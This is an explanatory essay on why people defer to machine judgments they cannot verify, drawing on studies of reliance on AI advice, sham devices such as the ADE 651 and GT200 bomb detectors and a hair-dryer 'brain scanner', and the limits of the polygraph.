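# Why people defer to machine judgments they cannot check

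## What it takes to check a machine's judgment

Cardiologists read an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, by eye. Software can now report from the same tracing that the heart is pumping too weakly, even when the tracing looks normal to a cardiologist. The doctor cannot confirm this by studying the tracing more closely. An ultrasound scan would show whether the software is right, but someone first has to decide whether to order one, and the software's report may be the only reason to do so.

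A machine's judgment is uncheckable if its user cannot tell, at the time of use, whether it is right in that particular case. A doctor who acts on such a judgment defers to the machine, adopting the judgment because the machine gave it and without having confirmed it. The same problem arises with lie detectors, forensic software and AI systems that do research. People have erred in both directions, trusting devices that measured nothing and overruling software that was more accurate than they were.

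### Five ways to check

A person can check a machine's judgment by looking for themselves, waiting for the outcome, weighing the machine's reasons, asking an independent source, or testing the machine on cases with known answers.

The easiest check is to look at the evidence directly, and where that works there isn't much of a problem. A doctor with AI advice on a mammogram can read the mammogram. This fails when people can't see the relevant pattern. The heart trace contains a pattern, but the cardiologist can't see it. Lies in written statements are even harder to check, because nobody can see a reliable pattern and it is unclear whether one exists.

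Some judgments that are hard to check now will be easy to check later. *Experts* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, gives the example of a solar eclipse forecast for Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether the forecast was right, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see. A doctor, however, has to decide before the outcome is known. Some outcomes also never arrive, and others can no longer be observed because people acted on the machine's judgment. If a patient gets treatment after a warning and stays well, nobody learns whether the warning was correct.

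A machine's output may also come with reasons, such as a list of the words or image regions that most affected it, but complexity makes these reasons hard to check. Goldman, writing about human experts, points out that a novice usually can't judge whether an expert's premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. The user of a program that combines millions of numbers is in the same position, and any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the calculation.

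Asking someone else helps only if they can examine the question. Secrecy often prevents this, because an outside analyst can't rerun a calculation when the company keeps its method confidential. The second source must also be independent, in a sense Goldman defines with probabilities. If source X has endorsed a claim and Y then endorses it too, Y's endorsement is further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. A follower who believes whatever a guru believes fails this condition, and so does one who follows the guru 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false. A thousand such followers add no evidence, and two programs that learned from the same mislabelled data may add very little to each other. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that the principle holds in general and argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate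 assumption. But it is hard to see how this objection could make a second printout from the same program count as further evidence.

Another way to check a machine is to test it on cases with ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the machine. In a blind test, the tester hides the answers from both the machine and its operator and counts how often the machine is right. An operator who knows the answers can steer the result without meaning to. A machine that has been in use for a while may also have a track record, a count of how often it was right on past cases whose ground truth later became known. Both methods require ground truth. Ultrasound can establish whether a heart is weak, but it is hard to assemble a large collection of real statements that are certainly lies.

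Even a perfect test shows only the rate at which the machine is right. The user still doesn't know whether a particular answer is correct, and has to decide what to do with that rate.

### What disagreement can reveal

Many people skip all this and use the machine for a while to see how often it seems wrong. How well that works depends on how good they are at the task themselves.

Take a question with two equally common answers. A person answers correctly with probability p and a machine with probability q. Assume that their errors are independent (the person's mistakes do not tend to fall on the same cases as the machine's) and symmetric (neither answer attracts more mistakes than the other). With only two answers available, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

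D = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

which rearranges to

D = ½ − ½(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

In the rearranged form, the machine's quality appears only once, multiplied by 2p − 1. That factor is 1 for a person who is always right and 0 for a person who is guessing. So the person's own skill determines how much the machine's quality affects how often the two disagree, and if the person is guessing, the machine's quality has no effect.

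| Person's accuracy (p) | Disagreement with a 99% accurate machine | Disagreement with a coin-flipping machine | Cases needed to tell the two machines apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10.8% | 50% | about 7 |
| 0.7 | 30.4% | 50% | about 26 |
| 0.55 | 45.1% | 50% | about 420 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

The last column gives the number of cases needed for the gap between the two rates to reach two standard errors, a common rough threshold for ruling out chance. In the first row, a skilled person would notice a worthless machine within a day. In the last row, an excellent machine and a worthless one would each contradict the user's guess half the time, no matter how many cases the user counted.

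If anything, the table overstates how much a user can learn from disagreements. Because p and q are interchangeable in the formula, a disagreement rate of 10.8% fits a 90% accurate person with a 99% accurate machine just as well as the reverse, and a user who doesn't know their own accuracy can't tell which is weaker. If the errors are not independent, and the same cases mislead both person and machine, they will agree on wrong answers.

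What should the person do when they disagree? The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, and taking logarithms of odds turns the combining of independent evidence into addition. Suppose the person leans towards answer A and the machine reports B. Starting from even odds, the log-odds of A are

ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.99 this comes to 2.20 − 4.60 = −2.40, or odds of 11 to 1 in favour of the machine's answer. A person who overrides the machine here will be wrong in eleven of every twelve such cases. With p = 0.5 the first term is zero, and any machine better than a coin decides the matter alone. (If the two answers are not equally common, a third term enters for the base rate, which is how common the thing being looked for is among the cases examined. For a condition present in one case in a hundred, that term is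 −4.60. It exactly cancels a positive report from the 99% accurate machine and leaves the guessing user at even odds.)

It is therefore rational for people to follow a machine they believe is reliable, and the case for doing so is clearer the less they can judge for themselves. But a person who wrongly believes that a coin-flipping device is 99% accurate will follow it just as confidently, for the same reason. Someone who is right 90% of the time without the device (p = 0.9) would soon notice the mistake, because they expect to disagree with it about one time in nine and actually disagree half the time. Someone who is right only half the time (p = 0.5) would not notice, because they expect to disagree half the time whether or not the device is accurate. They would also fail to notice if they were wrong to distrust a good machine. Whether their trust or distrust is justified then depends on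 where they got their belief about the machine's accuracy (q), which could be a blind test, a colleague's recommendation or a sales presentation.

Philosophers first studied this problem with human experts. John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), argues that a layperson can rationally believe something without having any evidence for it, if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. One of his examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not say how the team arrived at a given number in it. He thinks refusing to defer is usually irrational, because the layperson's own inquiry would be cruder than the expert's, though grounds for suspecting bias or bad faith can justify refusing. Checking one expert by asking others only lengthens the chain of dependence. Goldman objects to Hardwig's later description of such trust as blind. He lists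 five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree, credentials and other appraisals by experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, since novices can verify some predictions afterwards, such as the eclipse, that they could not have made themselves. But he concedes that a juror in a trial cannot collect track records. The argument applies to machines too, but less fully. Hardwig identifies experts by their sustained inquiry, which a layperson can often find out about even without understanding the conclusions. A machine has no career to look into, and its maker's credentials and interests are only indirect evidence, so people have to rely more on track records and blind tests.

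### Following a wrong machine, refusing a right one

Researchers who study how people use automated advice call it overreliance when someone follows a machine that is wrong, and underreliance when someone rejects a machine that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that reliance is a behaviour whereas trust is an attitude, so a busy person may rely on a machine they don't much trust because it saves time. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, which can mean acting on its false alarms or missing what it does not flag. Underreliance has had less attention, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that it can do as much harm, and that some users hesitate to accept predictions from models substantially more accurate than people.

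The rates of overreliance and underreliance mean little separately, because a person can bring either one to zero by rejecting or accepting every output. The more useful measure is discrimination, a person's ability to tell a machine's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to make this distinction and act on it.

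To measure any of this, experimenters need cases in which they know that the machine is wrong. Good machines are rarely wrong, so experimenters plant errors: they select cases the machine got wrong, or make the wrong advice up. (Some have done this to radiologists reading mammograms.) In the usual design a participant answers a question, sees the advice, and answers again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative results into four outcomes:

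- The person starts right, the advice is wrong, and the person switches. This is overreliance.
- The person starts right, the advice is wrong, and the person holds firm, which is correct.
- The person starts wrong, the advice is right, and the person switches, which is also correct.
- The person starts wrong, the advice is right, and the person holds firm. This is underreliance.

When a person and a machine agree from the start, researchers cannot tell whether the advice influenced the person. Studies that only count how often people end up agreeing with the machine mix these cases with actual reliance. For numerical estimates, researchers use "weight of advice", which is how far the person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two.

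People can be poor at telling a machine's right answers from its wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test items that were passed to people because an AI model had low confidence in its answers. Participants who saw the model's suggestions adopted 77.0% of the correct ones and 61.0% of the wrong ones. These items were hard by design (the model got 46 of the 122 right), so the figures shouldn't be applied to easy work, but people most want advice on hard items.

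Making people more cautious does not by itself teach them when to rely on a machine. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 participants solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with AI help. The researchers tried a standing disclaimer, highlighting of low-confidence words in the model's output, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally did not make people better at judging when to follow the machine. In some conditions, people even became more confident after deciding badly.

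### When the question is hard to judge

The arithmetic implies that people should give their own judgment less weight as it gets less reliable. People do this, though often without noticing. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), Muzafer Sherif showed people a fixed point of light in a dark room. Such a light seems to drift in total darkness, and Sherif asked them how far it had moved. Each of 19 people tested alone settled into a personal range, with median estimates from 0.36 to 9.62 inches. In groups of two or three the estimates converged, and people who had started in a group kept to its standard when they were later tested alone. Only about a quarter said that the others had influenced them.

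The experimenter also influenced what people reported. Sherif told twenty students in Ankara that the light would move in a particular direction, right or left, and they reported that direction in 837 of 1,000 judgments. A follow-up, *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937), reports that the remark "you are underestimating the distances" could raise estimates from about three inches to five or six.

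One participant checked whether the light was moving by holding a finger between his eye and the light, and he noticed that the light never crossed it. In that session, the most common answer from all three members of his group was that the light hadn't moved. Before the next session, the experimenter told them not to move any part of their bodies, and the most common answer rose to four inches and stayed there.

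Sherif's participants relied on other people's judgments. Three more recent online experiments, with 1,500 participants in all, compared the influence of other people with that of an algorithm. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw some advice, and could then revise their estimate. The advice was labeled as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two experiments, the advice was the true count under both labels. Participants relied on advice more when the photograph was hard, and the extra weight they gave to the algorithm over the crowd grew by just under four percentage points on hard photographs. This effect was small but nearly identical in all three experiments. In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true count. Participants gave this bad advice less weight, and the reduction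 was larger for the algorithm than for the crowd. They could therefore still tell good advice from bad to some extent, on a task where a second look at the photograph can reveal that an answer is twice the true count.

Explaining a machine's advice gives users something to inspect, but the results are mixed. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that explanations can raise acceptance of correct and incorrect recommendations alike. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, suspected that the difficulty of the task was part of the reason. They had 200 people read short biographies and pick each person's profession from a list of five. Everyone saw a simple model's answer above each biography, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against that answer. The researchers had chosen 14 biographies that the model got wrong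 and that most of a dozen volunteers, working alone, had answered differently from the model. Each participant saw five of these, mixed in with 14 that the model got right. Participants never learned how accurate the model was or which of their own answers were correct.

Zhang and colleagues scored difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI help. An "easy" biography therefore has an obvious answer, even if that answer is wrong. Agreement with the wrong model rose steeply with difficulty. On easy biographies, the highlights made people less likely to follow the wrong model. This benefit shrank as the decisions got harder and disappeared for the hardest, where the trend, if anything, was towards explanations increasing overreliance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to compare the explanation with, which puts them near the bottom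 row of the table above.

The study's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. The effect of explanations varied significantly with difficulty when measured by how often people agreed with the model's wrong advice, but not when measured by how often they chose the correct profession. When the researchers split the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared each condition with the answers people gave without AI, the differences between explained and unexplained advice were not significant in any group. They also warn that they tested only one task and one style of explanation. The evidence is clearer that wrong advice swayed people at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect as AI systems improve, because those that remain will look more convincing.

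Evidence about the case itself seems to work better than highlights like Zhang's, which described the workings of the machine. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated whether statements were factually correct with the help of an AI assistant. The forms of help that raised accuracy most when the assistant was right also lowered it most when the assistant was wrong. When the assistant showed only search results and the evidence it had found, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the statements it had judged correctly and did not fall on the others. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people AI verdicts on disputed claims together with the documents behind them. Participants named the documents as their most useful source whether or not the AI was right, though they turned to them less when a written explanation was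 available. In pilot sessions with unlimited time, people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the task and set a five-minute limit. Both experiments used claims that a lay reader can compare with a written page, which is much easier than what a cardiologist faces with a normal-looking trace.

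## Devices that measured nothing and were believed

People may follow an accurate machine because it is accurate or for other reasons. When they believe a machine that measures nothing, only the other reasons can explain it. Psychologists have built such machines for experiments, and fraudsters have sold them to armies.

### A brain scanner made from a hair dryer

For *Empirical neuroenchantment* (2014), Ali, Lifshitz and Raz told 58 undergraduates at McGill University in Montreal that a new scanner could read their minds. They had built it from 1960s medical scrap and the dome of an old salon hair dryer. Each student chose a two-digit number, a three-digit number, a colour and a country, wrote them down and pocketed the paper. The experimenter taped electrodes that did nothing to the student's face and positioned the dome, and a recorded video of rotating brain slices played during the "scan".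 The computer then displayed the student's choices, which the experimenter had obtained with a magician's trick.

Some 76% of the students believed in the equipment, meaning that they rated its believability at 4 or more on a scale from 0 to 6. Twenty-six of the 58 had particular reason to doubt it. They came from an advanced course on brain imaging taught by Raz, who told the class repeatedly that mind-reading was impossible and put the point in the final exam. He also talked about his past as a mentalist, a magician who pretends to read minds, and ran demonstrations in class. About 65% of this group believed in the scanner anyway. (The overall figure implies about 84% among the other students, so the course seems to have helped somewhat.)

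Ali and colleagues interpret this as a failure of critical thinking, but they also raise the objection that the students may have been sensible to defer to specialists, especially after seeing the system do what it promised. This objection has some force. If all numbers were equally likely, a guesser would get both of a student's numbers right about once in 81,000 attempts. People have favourite numbers, so the real odds are better, but the students could still reasonably rule out luck. However, the demonstration was not a blind test, so they couldn't rule out a trick. Raz's own students knew that their teacher performed tricks of exactly this kind, which makes their 65% harder to excuse than the 76%.

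Seeing the scanner succeed also made both groups think it more likely that the machine could work out even more complex thoughts. However, the study had no comparison group without a scanner, and Ali and colleagues concede that they can't separate the machine's influence from that of the scientists running it.

Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2022), in *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic*, also used magic to convince people that a sham machine worked. They led 59 participants to believe that it could infer their preferences, detect their errors and reveal their deep-seated attitudes. The participants then received randomly assigned positive or negative feedback about their brain's supposed attitude to charity. About 80% of people in both groups rationalised the feedback, and their stated attitudes shifted in its direction.

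Like the false polygraph results that have persuaded some people, the feedback concerned something people might have claimed to know for themselves. But a "deep-seated" attitude is by definition one a person may not have noticed, so they can't tell by introspection whether the machine is right. The feedback did not change how much people donated. Perhaps they accepted it only superficially, or 59 people may have been too few to reveal a small effect.

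### Flattering predictions and random advice

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, gave people sham predictions without the kind of convincing demonstration that came with the sham scanners. The 238 participants gave their birth details, took a short personality test and played an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. Each then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly derived from astrology, from their personality and from an AI model's analysis of their behaviour. The researchers had written the predictions in advance. Half the participants read that they invested rationally and would earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

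The statistical model estimates that women with a bachelor's degree, its reference group, rated the validity of the flattering AI prediction at about 5.1 out of 7. The flattering astrological prediction scored 0.66 points lower, while the personality one scored about the same as the AI one. Unflattering predictions scored 1.19 points lower than flattering ones, whatever their source, which puts the unflattering AI prediction at about 3.9, just below the midpoint of the scale. So part of what looks like belief in AI is agreement with a compliment. Lee and colleagues suggest that the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of oneself, influenced these ratings.

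Participants who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that people approach AI less rationally than its reputation suggests. The correlation is weak evidence for this because, in the published examples, the three predictions have the same wording after their opening lines, so anyone who thought the description fitted them had a reason to endorse all three. A separate questionnaire about beliefs such as psychics and unlucky numbers is more informative. Scores ran from 15 to 95, and each additional point went with a 0.02-point increase in how valid people found the AI prediction. Neither an analytical thinking style nor familiarity with AI, astrology or personality psychology made a significant difference to perceived validity.

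Rating a prediction as valid has no consequences for the rater, so it matters whether people also change their decisions. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not learn during the task whether any answer was correct.

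| | Laboratory (135 students) | Online (423 adults) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Switched when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People who kept their first answer had initially been more confident than people who switched, at about 66 versus 49 on a 100-point scale in the laboratory and 67 versus 50 online. People whose first answer was right were also less likely to switch. They therefore had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it must have come from their own memory, since the robot's advice gave no information about which answers were right. The robot's appearance mattered little. Online participants switched 65.1% of the time for a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text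 box, and about 68% of the time for a humanoid that talked and gestured.

Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Switching was reasonable given that belief, but the belief was wrong. Holbrook and colleagues remark that people might have inferred that an adviser who disagreed half the time was faulty. But twelve trials are too few for someone who is right about 70% of the time to tell a random adviser from an excellent one. According to UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024), Holbrook wants people to apply doubt to AI consistently. Such doubt would have helped these participants, but it would have hurt them if the robot had been good at the task.

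Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble how armies identify targets, and none of the participants took part as military experts. People may also defer more selectively on other kinds of question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, people with a robot adviser often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. These self-reports are not conclusive, since most of Sherif's participants did not notice that others had influenced them. Still, it would make sense for people to defer to a machine more readily about what a photograph showed, which they expect machines to remember well, than about whether it is right to kill someone.

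### Bomb detectors with nothing inside

The ADE 651 was a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna. James McCormick, a British businessman, sold it as a detector of explosives, ivory and $100 bills. According to the BBC's *Fake bomb detectors 'destroyed lives'*, he had started by buying novelty golf-ball finders for less than $20 each and putting his company's labels on them. He later charged up to $55,000 for the ADE 651. His main customer was Iraq, where guards used it at almost every checkpoint in Baghdad. Another British businessman, Gary Bolton, sold a similar device called the GT200 to buyers including the Mexican and Thai armed forces.

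The user of an ADE 651 put a small amount of the target substance in a jar with a sticker, which was supposed to absorb the vapours. The user then put the sticker on a plastic card, passed the card through a reader and inserted it into the device, whose antenna would supposedly point towards the substance. The device had no working electronics. *Placebo bomb detectors* (2010), a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper by a Cambridge security researcher who examined some of the cards, reports that they contained anti-theft tags, probably because these were cheap, flat and looked vaguely electronic. Military operators of the GT200 told a Mexican court that every substance gives off a characteristic magnetic field and that static electricity from the operator powers the cards.

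The user's hand moved the antenna. Small movements that a person makes without noticing, known as the ideomotor effect, are enough to swing a loose antenna. An operator who thinks a car looks suspicious may tilt the handle slightly and see the antenna turn towards the car. The reading comes from the operator's own suspicion but looks like independent confirmation. Some readings may have been right, because an experienced soldier's hunches sometimes are.

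Two Mexican physicists tested the GT200, a "molecular detector", in October 2011 after a judge in a drug case ordered a test. *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) describes the results. Two army operators signed a statement that the conditions were suitable, and one of them chose where to place eight cardboard boxes in a large ballroom. In the first stage, he hid more than 1,600 stimulant pills and four bullets in one box while everyone watched, and the other operator found them with the GT200 in all four attempts. In the second stage, coin tosses decided which box to use, and neither the person searching nor the experimenter with him knew which it was. The operators found the right box in 3 of 20 attempts, while guessing would give 2.5 on average.

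The difference between the stages also explains why a useless device can seem to work to its users. Whenever an operator knows where the target is, as in a training exercise, the antenna points to it. Salesmen exploited this. According to a City of London detective in the BBC's *The story of the fake bomb detectors*, they rigged demonstrations to succeed, publicly humiliated sceptics, and told users not to open the device because of the "sensitive technology" inside.

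### Explaining the failures

Both Mexican operators seemed fully confident before the test, and they had an explanation for each problem. The first said that the GT200 stops working when its operator is tired. The second, who took over after five failed searches, suspected that an envelope smelling of marijuana had contaminated the boxes. He was not looking for marijuana, but he had put a marijuana card into the device because he thought an extra card made it more powerful. Later, the first operator noted that the antenna often pointed to a box next to the right one and said that it indicated only the general area. The manual gave an error of two metres, and the boxes stood about six metres apart. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís had included the first stage, in which the operator knew where to look, to rule out such excuses in advance. The same room, boxes and pills had caused no trouble in that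 stage.

Outside a test, nobody has such a comparison, and false alarms were easy to excuse because every real detector produces some. As the sceptical investigator Benjamin Radford says in ASIS International's *Detecting a Fake*, users took a false alarm to mean that this machine, like any other, was sometimes wrong. The GT200's manufacturer made false alarms even easier to excuse by saying that the device could detect picograms (trillionths of a gram) of a substance up to five kilometres away. If that were true, finding nothing after an alarm would prove very little, because the antenna might have reacted to an invisible trace or to something down the road. Iraqi police blamed many of their alarms on perfume.

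People the GT200 pointed at had no good way to contest the reading. Thai soldiers used the device to look for traces of explosives on Malay Muslim men in the south of the country. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand Stop Using Discredited Explosives Detector* (2010) cites local civil rights lawyers who attributed about 10% of arrests of suspected insurgents since 2007 to GT200 readings. Justice Ministry officials said the readings could not be used as evidence in court, but the army used them as grounds to detain people, initially for up to 30 days. Human Rights Watch's Asia director said soldiers had tortured many of the people they arrested in this way.

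Few people were in a position to notice the bombs that the devices missed. If one vehicle in 10,000 carries a bomb, an antenna that never moves will be right about the other 9,999, and every safe crossing will look like a success. When a guard at Karachi airport waved an ADE 651 along the side of an Intercept reporter's car, nothing about the check seemed wrong, because there was no bomb in the car. A bomb that does get through may explode far from the checkpoint or checkpoints that missed it. Iraq's interior ministry had evidence that one vehicle loaded with rockets and missiles had passed 23 checkpoints that used the device. Radford points out that after an explosion, people look after the injured and hunt for the culprit before anyone thinks about the detector.

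In Thailand, people eventually began to doubt the GT200 because it missed bombs. The army had been buying the device since 2005. Thai PBS World's *GT200* traces the growing suspicion to late 2009, when the device failed to prevent two bombings two weeks apart, the first of them fatal.

The Thai science ministry ran a blind test of the GT200 in February 2010. Testers placed explosives in one of four boxes, and the device indicated the right box in 4 of 20 trials, according to Reuters' *Government halts purchase of British-made bomb detector* (2010). Guessing would give five on average. Human Rights Watch called this worse than a roll of the dice, but the shortfall could easily be chance, because a guesser would score four or less about 41% of the time. The result is much stronger evidence that the device wasn't useful, since a detector that was right half the time would score this low in only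 about six tests out of 1,000. Across the Thai and Mexican blind tests, operators found the target 7 times in 40, and guessing would give 7.5 on average.

Governments could have known much earlier. The FBI declared an earlier version, the Quadro Tracker, a fraud in 1996. In 2001 a British Home Office scientist tested another, the Mole, and warned government departments that using it could be dangerous. Each time, the sellers renamed the device and moved on to buyers elsewhere, so it started without its old bad record. British courts sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison and Bolton to seven in 2013. The following year Samuel Tree, who had assembled a version called the Alpha 6 in his garden shed, received three and a half years.

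### Bribes, orders and belief

Many of the people who bought and used these devices may not have been fooled by them. *R v McCormick*, a post about the trial on the lawyer's blog View from LL2, argues that most of the officials who bought the detectors knew they were worthless and wanted the kickbacks. The evidence is strong for Iraq, where the interior ministry's inspector general found that 75% of the contract's value went back to Iraqi officials, and where the head of the Baghdad bomb squad went to prison for corruption. Prices also fit this account. Buyers described in the post as duped rather than bribed, including a UN programme, paid as little as $5,000 for a GT200, while Mexican agencies paid around $20,000 and some Thai agencies up to $48,000.

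Bribes explain why the devices were bought better than why they were used, since the people who used them rarely signed the contracts. Some used them because they were ordered to. In a leaked US embassy cable quoted by View from LL2, the bomb squad in Thailand's Yala province told diplomats that they had never thought the GT200 worked but had orders to use it. Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out* reports that troops worried about their own safety because of too much reliance on the readings. A soldier who waves the device at a checkpoint may therefore be obeying a superior without deferring to the device, so the number of devices in service is a poor measure of how many people believed in them.

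Some users seem to have sincerely believed in the devices. Before the blind test, one of the Mexican operators worried that sick neighbours might be taking medicine that would confuse the antenna, and had a table of coffee and soft drinks removed from the room. Someone who knew the device was empty would have had little reason to do this unless he was preparing excuses, which is possible, since the army's reputation was at stake. But nobody bribed the students under the hair dryer or ordered Holbrook's participants to switch, and most of them still went along with a worthless machine, so sincere belief among soldiers can be explained without corruption. The experiments can't show how common that belief was at checkpoints, where a mistake could kill the person making it.

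After the Thai test, the prime minister stopped new purchases but did not ban the device, and the army went on using it. Commanders who gave it up would have had to admit that they had wasted money and endangered people. The psychiatrist Raj Persaud suggests in ASIS International that users may have kept using the device even after they suspected it was fake, because they desperately needed something and had no alternative. Porntip Rojanasunan, who headed Thailand's forensic institute, later said that officials "got peace of mind" from a device that other countries used.

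People kept making excuses like those in the Mexican ballroom after the convictions. In 2014 a general at Iraq's interior ministry conceded that the detectors were not working "to the required level" and suggested that the weather or the policemen might be affecting them. Guards were still using them at checkpoints across Baghdad. Iraq banned them only after a bombing in July 2016, a delay that The Express Tribune's *Fake bomb detectors* attributes to government corruption.

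## The polygraph

Unlike the ADE 651, a polygraph does measure something. It records blood pressure, pulse, breathing and sweating while a person answers questions. An examiner then has to infer from signs such as a faster pulse whether the person lied, and nobody who acts on that conclusion can check it at the time.

### From a faster pulse to a verdict

A polygraph exam usually has three parts, according to an examiner quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The examiner first interviews the person and may show them the questions in advance to calm their nerves. The examiner then runs the test, asking around a dozen questions with a short pause before each answer. Afterwards the two discuss the results, and the person can offer an explanation while the examiner can press for a confession.

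Everyone is nervous, so the examiner needs something to compare the reactions with. In the comparison-question test, a common method, the examiner mixes accusations ("Did you take the money?") with neutral questions and with comparison questions about wrongdoing in general ("Have you ever stolen anything?"). Almost anyone should feel uneasy about answering no to a comparison question. The theory is that innocent people will react more strongly to the comparison questions and guilty people more strongly to the accusations. Under one widely used scoring system, the examiner scores each accusation against a comparison question, from −3 if the accusation produced a much larger reaction to +3 if the comparison question did. A total of +6 or more counts as truthful, −6 or less counts as deceptive, and anything in between is inconclusive.

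But an innocent murder suspect has good reason to find the accusation more frightening than a question about shoplifting. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists advising the US government, concludes that none of the responses a polygraph records is unique to lying. A truthful person's fear of being disbelieved can produce them too. The committee cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think them guilty. Liars can also alter all of these responses deliberately, through mental or physical effort, and the committee worried that the spies with the most to lose would be the ones who learned how.

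### Confessions as ground truth

The polygraph's accuracy is hard to measure. In laboratory studies, volunteers commit a pretend crime and then deny it, so researchers know who is lying, but the liars have little to fear from being caught. Studies of real suspects avoid this problem, but researchers must then find out who was guilty, and they have often relied on confessions.

Confessions are a poor check on the polygraph's accuracy because the test helps to produce them. Suppose an examiner secretly decides each verdict by tossing a coin. Of 100 guilty suspects, 50 fail. The examiner interrogates those 50, and 20 confess. The other 50 pass and go home without being interrogated. A researcher who later collects the confirmed cases will find 20 guilty suspects, all of whom failed, and may conclude that the test never misses a guilty person. The psychologist William Iacono has long made this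 argument against field studies of the polygraph. If an innocent person fails and then falsely confesses, the researcher will count that as a correct result too.

The committee objected to field studies on similar grounds. Many included cases whose outcome the exam had influenced, or examiners who already knew the other evidence. The committee based its estimates on 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most using mock crimes. It concluded that tests about a specific incident can separate lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the suspects have no training in beating them. It thought these studies overstated accuracy in practice, but it could not estimate by how much. Expert opinion has ranged widely. In *United States v. Scheffer*, a US Supreme Court case about polygraph evidence, Justice Clarence Thomas (1998) cited an estimate of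 87% accuracy from laboratory studies and another, from field studies, of little better than a coin toss.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Government agencies mostly use the polygraph to screen staff. With no particular incident to ask about, examiners ask vague questions ("Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?"), and two people with the same minor lapse may react quite differently. The committee thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in screening than in criminal cases. The low base rate of guilty people among those screened is an even bigger problem.

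The committee imagined 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies, and gave the polygraph an accuracy index of 0.90, which was higher than the research supported. An index of 0.90 means that, nine times in ten, a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller's. The agency can choose how suspicious a chart must look before someone fails. The first four rows of the table give the committee's numbers for two such thresholds, and the last two rows follow from them.

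| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | about 1 in 20 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | about 1 in 1,245 |

At the strict threshold, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees fail, so failing multiplies the odds of guilt by five. If a theft suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent before the test, failing would make guilt five times as likely as innocence. But an employee whose odds of being a spy were 1 to 999 before the test has odds of only 1 to 200 after failing it.

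Declaring everyone loyal without a test would classify 99.9% of employees correctly, compared with 99.5% at the lenient threshold. Passing means very little at this threshold too, since it lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

The committee concluded that polygraph screening was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on. Doctors also screen with imperfect tests, but they can usually give a better test to people who test positive. No such follow-up exists for the polygraph. If agencies did screen, the committee wanted them to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

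### The person in the chair

A polygraph can lead someone to tell the truth without detecting anything. Around 1980, a man accused of stabbing his brother-in-law told psychiatrists at an Ottawa hospital that he had been drinking and remembered nothing. The psychiatrist in charge had already drafted a report recommending that the court not hold him responsible. But the man expected the polygraph to expose his lie, so when he walked in for the test, before the examiner had asked a question, he admitted that he had invented the memory loss.

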